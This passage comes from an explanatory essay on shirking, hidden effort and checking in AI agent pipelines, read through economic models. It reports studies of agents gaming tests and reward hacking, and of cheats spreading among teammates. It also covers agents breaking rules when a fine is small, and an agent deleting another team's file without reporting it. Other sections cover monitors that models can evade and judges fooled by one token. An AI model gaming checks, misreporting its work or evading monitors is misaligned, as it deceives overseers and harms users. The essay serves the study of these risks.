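| The agent stops early with budget left | Only if training favoured brevity | Apparently | Partly | Closest to hidden effort | Incentives in training, or an instruction to continue |
| The agent games its tests | Sometimes | Often | Yes, if the operator sees only the test results | Hidden effort, but misdirected | Incentives in training, selection and better tests |

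An operator who sets a low reasoning budget is like an employer who allows an inspector five minutes per file. The employer chose the limit and saves the money, so the inspector isn't shirking if the limit leads to errors. This is less clear when the model decides how much of the budget to use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, customers can set an effort level for Anthropic's models, but the model then decides when to think and how much. The model therefore has some choice, though the customer still pays for the thinking.

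Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may write correct code on one attempt and faulty code on the next. Luck affects people's work too, and bonuses still motivate them because effort improves their odds. But if an agent is already working as carefully as it can, only another attempt or a repair will help. If an agent gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and its errors on separate attempts are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is wrong only about 10% of the time.

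Repeated attempts also help identify a task that is beyond the agent, because the agent keeps failing at it. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2 left most of the hardest puzzles unsolved even with large token budgets. Rewarding them for trying harder would have done little. The usual remedy for this kind of failure is a newer model, and newer models have since overtaken both GPT-5 and Kimi K2.

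An agent that stops early could belong in any of the three categories. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by measuring how often a model finishes, how often its finished answers are correct, and how long those answers are. A model that finishes 60 of 100 tasks and gets them all right scores 60%, as does a model that finishes all 100 and gets 60 right. The first may only need more room to finish, but the second needs to reason better.

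Neither of those models is shirking. An agent that declares its work finished with plenty of budget left and an obvious test still to run comes closer to shirking. In the comparison of checking methods described earlier, accuracy rose when the system blocked writers from finishing, so some of them had evidently stopped before doing all they could. The operator could correct this with a standing instruction, without offering the writer anything in return.

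Test-gaming, also known as reward hacking, means passing a check without doing what the check was supposed to verify. An agent might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. There is fairly good evidence that agents often do this knowingly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway.

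Whether gaming a test saves effort is less clear. MIRI notes that several sources have seen exploits grow to include more steps and more complicated ones. An agent that works through a long exploit is working hard at what the reward measures, but the result isn't what the principal wanted, as with the Continental staff who hurried the planes that were about to count as late.

### Agents that learn to free-ride

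Two agents trained together on a shared reward can come to behave much like a team with a free rider. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on a mathematics problem. A planner breaks the problem into steps and comments on progress, and a solver does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions. Training reinforces or discourages every turn according to whether the final answer was right.

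The solver often returned a blank message, or just summarised or copied what the planner had written. To measure how much each message contributed, the researchers prevented the model from using that message and recorded how much this changed the model's predictions for the next one. Before training, both agents contributed substantially. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner came to do nearly all the reasoning.

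The researchers also developed a corrected training method, which they call Dr. MAMR. These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model:

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, not trained together | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, shared reward (ReMA) | 52.0% | 57.2% |
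| Two agents, corrected training (Dr. MAMR) | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Training on a shared reward improved the pair on average, but it still did worse than a single agent. With the correction, the pair did better than the single agent.

The cause was different from the one in the economic models. The four workers in the earlier example shirk because each receives only a quarter of any extra output. ReMA doesn't divide the reward, but the reward doesn't show which agent earned it, so a blank message in a successful conversation gets the same credit as a useful one.

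Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the training formula, which divided each conversation's reward by its number of rounds. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two rounds and another in six, each round of the shorter one gets three times as much reinforcement, other things equal. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them and in effect discouraged the agents from working together.

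This explanation is incomplete. The formula divides by a smaller number when a conversation is short, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer larger, not smaller as the researchers write. It therefore favours short conversations when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong. Their experiments are better evidence that the flaw mattered. When they restored the division but kept the rest of Dr. MAMR, the smaller model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%.

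Dr. MAMR removes the division. It also rewards messages that influence what comes next, and averages over similar messages from different attempts to estimate that influence more reliably. It lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this when the discarded work had been making a correct answer less likely or a wrong one more likely. On the olympiad problems, the score fell to 45.3% without the reward for influence and to 50.6% without the restarts.

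Rewarding influence is like trying to pay workers for their individual contributions when only the team's output is visible. A confident mistake can also change everything that follows, so influence doesn't guarantee usefulness. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by also rewarding correct final answers.

An instruction not to give trivial responses helped less. It raised the smaller model's score on a set of 500 problems from 74.4% to 75.6%, a difference of six problems that could easily be chance. The solver's influence recovered only partly.

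The researchers had expected agents that take turns to be less lazy, because a poor message spoils the conversation for the next agent. Winter's theory suggests why taking turns may not be enough. In that theory, a chain deters shirking when tasks are complements and the next worker would respond to shirking by giving up. ReMA's planner instead took over the solver's work, so the two roles were closer to substitutes.

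Free-riding also occurs outside ReMA. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists it among five recurring ways in which agents exploit the rewards of joint training. In another, an orchestrating agent creates useless assistants to earn a bonus for running work in parallel. A pipeline like Missions would have these problems only if someone trained its agents on their joint results.

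### The firm behind the agent

Most operators rent their models from a provider, which can save money by delivering less than it bills for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could bill for the version of Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters but answer with the 70-billion version, or with a compressed copy that needs less computing power. The provider chooses which model to run and knows what it ran, while the operator sees only the text. This is hidden effort in the full economic sense, with the provider as the worker.

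An auditor can test for substitution by sending prompts and comparing the answers with those from a genuine copy. A provider can make this harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If it sends 5% of requests there, an auditor who sends 20 prompts has a 36% chance of never reaching the cheaper model. Even if a few prompts reach it, the answers may not look unusual.

Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, so an auditor who compares them with a single reference copy may wrongly accuse some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore requires its audit to flag each honest provider in the study no more than 10% of the time.

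*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit that estimates what share of answers came from a different model. When the true share was 100%, the estimate averaged 53%. When the right model answered every prompt but with a slightly different randomness setting, the estimate was 4%. The audit could therefore distinguish full substitution from a small change in settings, though it greatly underestimated the substitution.

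The designers intended the audit to also ignore changes in the effort setting, because they count these as honest adjustments. That makes sense for detecting a substituted model, but a provider that served the right model and quietly reduced its reasoning might pass.

Providers can also overstate their work. They usually charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), the model produces "Morocco" as one token and the provider bills for three. The paper describes this as moral hazard, because the provider sees how the model generated the text and the customer doesn't.

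*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character instead of by the token. Customers can count characters themselves, and the count doesn't depend on how the provider divides the text into tokens. Providers would then gain nothing by misreporting tokens, but they could still profit from a model that writes more than the task needs. Under a flat monthly fee, they would be tempted to have the model do as little as customers will tolerate.

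In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three methods of auditing token counts and found that a provider could systematically inflate its bills under them, because the auditor could examine only evidence the provider supplied. They recommend tying the count to something outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware, a cryptographic proof or a third party that runs the request again.

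These papers show what a dishonest provider could do, not how often providers do it. The usual economic remedies should work better on providers than on AI agents, because a provider can lose customers or owe a refund. The next agent in the pipeline could help by reporting a sudden drop in quality, but it sees only the work passed to it, whereas an auditor can choose the prompts and send them repeatedly.

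### Cheating rates by model

If training largely determines how a model behaves, an operator may gain more from choosing the right model than from trying to motivate the wrong one. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives some idea of how much the choice matters by measuring how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

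Some of the results were:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among nearby models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A checker would have to catch about 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to bring its rate down to GPT-6.2 Astra's unchecked rate.

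Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates were measured in Gray Swan's scenarios, and an operator's tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat.

AISI's tests ranked the companies differently. In July 2026, AISI reported on five earlier models that had to solve cybersecurity problems within set rules. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could miss some attempts.

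OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's in those tests, but OpenAI's newest models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's. The models and tasks were different, so the two sets of results don't conflict. They suggest that an operator should choose a model by version and test it on similar work, instead of trusting a company's name. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, are from the same family but had rates of 14.1% and 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests.

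AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. If so, incentives still matter, but mostly during training, when the developer decides which behaviour to reward. The operator then chooses among the finished models, whereas an employer can both choose a worker and change the worker's pay.

How often a model cheats can depend on what it has seen other agents do, so the rate isn't entirely fixed once training ends. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

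*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating measurable by building loopholes into programming tasks, so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one. This resembles Ann's secret removal of money from the till, except that the tester plants an opportunity to cheat instead of an error to find. The loopholes can't reveal kinds of cheating that the tester didn't think of.

### What the next agent could read

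Unlike the workers in Winter's chain, an AI agent would have to infer its predecessor's effort from the length of the work, the written reasoning or the log of actions.

The length of a model's output is a poor guide to its quality. In *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), accuracy on logic problems was 94.7% for the shortest answers and below 40% for the longest. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) found that models often used more tokens on legal questions they got wrong than on those they got right. On one set of questions, a Qwen3 model averaged 9,596 tokens and 78.7% accuracy, while GPT-5 averaged 3,189 tokens and 92.1%. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) included shortness among the possible signs of accurate reasoning because earlier researchers had often found that longer reasoning was less accurate.

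In these findings, longer answers are less accurate because harder problems take more tokens and still go wrong more often, not because more reasoning makes a model worse. Yang and colleagues' reviewers caught more bugs at higher reasoning settings. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on easy tasks and gets 95% right, and 5,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 50% right. Doubling the budget might raise these scores to 97% and 60%, but the longer answers, on the hard tasks, would still be less accurate.

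A successor that treated short work as a sign of shirking would therefore mainly suspect work on easy tasks. It would do better to compare the length with what the same model normally needs for similar work. The reported length may also come from the provider, which has a financial reason to inflate it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. A long explanation may therefore be useful to a successor, even though its length is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

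But the 72% figure implies that 28% of reward-hacking episodes include no explicit rationale. AISI also found that neither questioning the models nor examining their reasoning exposed all of the cheating. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

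The successor may not be able to read the reasoning. When *Beyond Training* surveyed providers in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers a summary of the reasoning and a token count, but not the original text. Some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out unless the customer asked for it, and one setting returned only a summary. A summary might not mention that the agent had considered a test and decided to skip it.

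Logs are better at showing whether an agent took a particular step. If the pipeline's own software records each command, a writer can't claim to have run a test that it never ran. Suppose careful and careless writers are equally common, and careful ones always run the tests before handing over their code, while careless ones do so half the time. If the log shows no test run, the writer must be careless. But a logged test run raises the chance that the writer was careful only from 1/2 to 2/3, because some careless writers also run the tests.

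Logs can't show how well an agent understood what it read. But if the log shows no test run, the next agent can run the tests itself without having to work out why the previous one skipped them.

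## Whether an AI agent works better because it will be checked

Deterrence in Winter's chain comes entirely from what the first worker foresees. An AI agent could be deterred in the same way only if it cared about the result, knew that a later agent would see its work, and expected that agent to act differently if the work was careless. These expectations might come from its context (the instructions and other text it can read during a run) or from training, if a checker graded the model's answers. Even if the agent has no such expectations, its developer might expect customers to check the work and train the model accordingly.

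### Announcing a review

*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) examined how context affects GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Prompts that hinted at an evaluation made the model's written reasoning longer by hundreds or thousands of characters, but accuracy improved modestly at best. Mentioning incentives changed the kinds of errors the model made more than the number of errors.

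Who the model is told is observing it may matter too. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models used the most varied vocabulary when the prompt described someone actively evaluating them. The effect was weaker when the prompt described the evaluators as AI auditors, as they would be in a pipeline. But varied vocabulary doesn't show that a model is working carefully, so neither experiment gives much reason to expect that announcing a review will reduce errors.

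Simply asking a model to do well has a clearer effect. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. AI judges compared pairs of results without seeing the prompts. When one prompt ended by stressing how important it was to perform well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. This prompt also produced longer texts, which the judges tended to favour, but the essays had deeper arguments and the translations were more fluent.

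Evidently, an operator could get better work from these models just by asking for it. This complicates any test of deterrence. If an operator writes "a reviewer will check this, so be careful" and the work improves, the improvement may come entirely from the words "be careful". A fair test would compare that prompt with the same prompt without the mention of a reviewer.

### Whether the agent has anything at stake

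Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they seem to prefer. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking based on them predicted about 94% of further choices.

The researchers then told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes. The judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The model did no better work when told it could save 1,000 lives than when the prompt put nothing at stake.

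The models did seem to hold back when the consequences were harmful. Work that would help a harmful cause beat work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time, but their results show that a model can state a consistent preference without working harder to satisfy it.

Penalties have stronger effects, though not always the intended ones. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required an environmentally certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied.

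The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

The small fine only equals the $2,400 the company saves by breaking the rule. If the chance of an audit were one in ten, the expected fine would be $240. Gemini 3 Flash therefore behaved as if it had weighed the fine against the saving. But in the usual economic theory of deterrence, adding a possible fine can't make breaking a rule more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a study of daycare centres, where more parents arrived late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents treated it as a price.

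News of an actual penalty worked better. In another version, which described the regulation without telling anyone to follow it, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the fine was small and unlikely. Compliance rose to 92% when the prompt added that another company had been fined. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

So some AI agents do take the chance of an audit into account. But in this experiment the company would pay the fine, and the agent had instructions to save the company money. A penalty that doesn't threaten a goal in the agent's instructions may have no effect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which an agent called Anchor had a profile with instructions to create conflict. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on, because in its reasoning it treated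 being reported as more conflict.

Expecting an audit can also make an agent less open. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes repeated games in which models reported how much different factors mattered. When the chance of an audit depended on what they reported, models more often reported zero for factors that had mattered. In the paper's theory, auditing at a minimum rate regardless of what the model reports restores honesty. A reviewer that checks only the code a writer has flagged as doubtful could create a similar problem.

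### A cheat that spreads

Vaid's study of reward hacking tested what agents do after seeing a teammate's work. Its 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

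When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Further experiments showed that most of this increase came from one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from the teams themselves and some problems may have tempted everyone more than others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

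| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This doesn't hold for all Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

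Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (about a third) still cheated.

Vaid came closest to testing a penalty by adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Because the line reported both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

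Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them code that works. Evidence supports both explanations. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, and relabelling the same code changed how many copied it. But cheating also rose among agents working alone, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, when they were shown a working cheat with no author or label.

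Warnings from honest teammates helped most before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. When two teammates warned about an unlabelled cheat, 2 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 61 of 80 when nobody gave a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round, and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12% instead of 30%.

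Cheating spread in a similar way among Google DeepMind agents, without a planted cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were writing mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

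### Imitation without deterrence

Vaid's agents copied cheating much as the later workers in Winter's chain copy shirking. But none of the experiments tested whether an agent cheats less when it knows that others might copy it.

A little indirect evidence comes from agents in a team, who could infer that teammates would see their code. With an empty record and no sentence about acceptance, 4 of 68 (about 6%) cheated, close to the 7% who cheated when working alone. Cheating was rare in both cases, so a small deterrent effect could have gone unnoticed.

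Letting agents see each other's work does harm if it leads them to imitate cheating but doesn't deter them from it. Suppose three AI agents work in sequence, and the project succeeds only if all three tasks do. As in Winter's example with α = 1/2, a task always succeeds if its agent works honestly and succeeds half the time if the agent cheats. Each agent normally cheats 5% of the time, but 94% of the time if it sees that the previous agent cheated.

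| Agents that cheat | Chance of success | How often, without visibility | How often, in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| One | 50% | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Two | 25% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 4.4% |

Visibility doesn't change how often all three agents are honest. But in a chain, one cheat often leads to more, so visibility lowers the project's chance of success from 92.7% to 90.0%. With ten agents, it falls from 77.6% to 64.6%. With the figures for GPT-4.1 from Vaid's controlled experiment (9% and 86%), it falls from 87.1% to 83.1% for three agents.

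Deterrence could offset the imitation that visibility causes. In the three-agent example, it would have to reduce how often agents cheat when they see no other agent cheating from 5% to about 3.6%, a drop of more than a quarter.

The 94% figure is probably too high for a pipeline whose agents do different jobs. Vaid's agents were solving the same problem as their teammates, so they could copy the method directly. When the same agent moved on to a new problem with an empty record, it cheated again 70% of the time if it had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

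### Going along with the group

Copying a cheat may be part of a wider tendency among language models to conform. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a model answered questions after seeing six other agents' opinions. On one measure, Llama3-70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed with one another and 32.6% when only three did.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested models that had first answered alone. When told that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer, they often switched to it. Methods for reducing this conformity that helped models keep a correct answer under pressure also made them less likely to accept a correction when they were wrong. An operator who told agents to ignore their predecessors could therefore lose some of the benefit of having them check one another.

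In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) wrote prompts in which the other agents were simulated auditors who supported a wrong answer. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 43% with two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected.

A model could also reach the right conclusion but not give it as its answer. In one setup with two auditors, the written reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. Auditors from the model's own family did more damage than a mixed group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also studies how conformity depends on who the other agents are.

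Shehata and Li compare this with people who put less effort into group work because they leave it to others. But their auditors also supplied a wrong answer, so the model may simply have believed them. A researcher could separate these explanations by telling the model about the auditors without revealing their answer.

If agents leave work to one another, expecting a check could make them less careful. An agent writing code might leave in a doubtful line because a reviewer comes next. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies this diffusion of responsibility among agents that have each been trained to behave well. It suggests that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent it.

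### Training against a checker

An agent may have learned from earlier checks even if it has no expectations about being checked during a run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a reward more likely. If a checker decides the reward, the model can learn to work carefully even when it doesn't know whether anyone will check a given piece of work.

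Models can also learn to think about the checker. In OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded and whether hidden tests might catch it. But in the scenarios they examined closely, its rate of misconduct went up and down with no significant overall change.

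A model trained to satisfy a checker may stop doing the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) document a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model to solve problems, with the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward if it judged the response correct.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. In later tests on one set of questions, the judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer 69% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 22% of the time.

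Zhao and colleagues fixed the weakness by training new judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. They added these to 160,000 existing examples, and the resulting judges rarely accepted empty answers. The original judge had failed even though it was given the reference answer. A reviewer agent that judges code without a reference answer could be easier to fool.

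Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it, because training can reinforce a trick only when both happen.

Suppose a model gives 256 answers in each step of training. If 2% of them use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the trick earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 1% of answers earns about 2.3, so the model will probably learn the first trick sooner. In the 12 main runs where a model exploited the judge, the trick with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate always came first, while the trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

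Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught their models to produce these tricks occasionally. Without this, the models showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where honest attempts usually failed and an accepted trick stood out. Training writers on tasks they can rarely complete may therefore teach them more about getting past the reviewer than about doing the task.

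Improving the checker can reduce this problem without removing it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a small judge eventually earned very high scores from it, while their ratings from a stronger judge fell very low. The ratings fell less when the small judge reasoned before scoring. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to insert praise for its own output. The remedy was to base part of the reward on fixed rules that the model's wording couldn't influence.

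Reward hacking can also persist in released models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a form of it first seen in GPT-5.1 appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.4.

### What the developer expects

A developer resembles the worker in the economic models more closely than an agent does. The developer knows that customers will examine its model's work, loses money if they leave, and can spend more on training to keep them. *Guardrails Between Agents* similarly argues that courts, contracts and regulators can influence the organisations that run agents, even when sanctions have no effect on the agents.

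This kind of deterrence would affect the next version of a model, not the rest of the current run. It also has its own free-rider problem. A small operator's checks barely affect a developer's income, but if those checks lead to a better model, every customer benefits. Operators who check only to protect their own products will therefore check less, and share fewer of their results, than would be best for customers as a group.

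## Checkers that make the same mistakes

If the prospect of a check does little to deter AI agents, the case for adding checkers to a pipeline depends on how many errors they catch together. That number depends on how often they miss the same errors.

Suppose 10% of a writer's outputs contain an error and each checker misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, three checkers together miss only 0.8% of errors, so 0.08% of outputs leave the pipeline with an error. Suppose instead that every checker misses the same 15% of errors and independently misses about 6% of the rest, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. With three checkers, 1.5% of outputs then leave with an error, almost 19 times as many.

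| Checkers | Faulty outputs, independent misses | Faulty outputs, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.53% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.50% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 1.50% |

An operator who tests the checkers one at a time can't tell which column applies, because each checker misses 20% of errors in both. When the checkers share a blind spot, adding a third, fourth or fifth catches almost no additional errors. Shrinking the blind spot from 15% of errors to 5% would reduce the share of faulty outputs after three checkers to 0.54%, even if the average miss rate stayed at 20%.

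These figures assume that a single objection gets an error fixed. Under that rule, adding a checker can't let more errors through, but it can cause more good work to be rejected. If three checkers each wrongly reject 4% of good outputs, together they reject 11.5% when their false alarms are independent, but only 4% when they all object to the same outputs. Checkers that make the same mistakes therefore reject less good work than independent checkers, but miss more errors.

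### Errors that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that its cost limited it mostly to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again.

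The method works best if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they may not, even if the programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely than average to make another fail.

The same reasoning applies to checkers. Let θ be the difficulty of an error, meaning the share of checkers in some large pool that would miss it. If an operator picks two checkers from the pool at random, the chance that both miss a given error is θ². Averaged over all errors,

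chance that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the share of errors both checkers would miss if their misses were independent. The variance adds to that share unless every error is equally hard to find. In the blind-spot example, θ is 1 for 15% of errors and about 0.06 for the rest. The average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.113, so both checkers miss 0.2² + 0.113, or about 15.3% of errors.

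Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins share the same conditions, even though neither affects the other.

Shared mistakes weaken majority voting even when each program rarely fails. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to do as well.

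Majority voting can even make failure more likely. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a single program fails 60% of the time, but a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time. This problem affects panels of reviewers that decide by majority, but not pipelines in which one objection is enough to reject an output.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how much difficulty varies in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not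 to discuss it with one another.

Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

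About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero or 180 degrees, but not both. These mistakes came from misunderstanding geometry or arithmetic. Other faults were slips, such as typing the wrong variable name.

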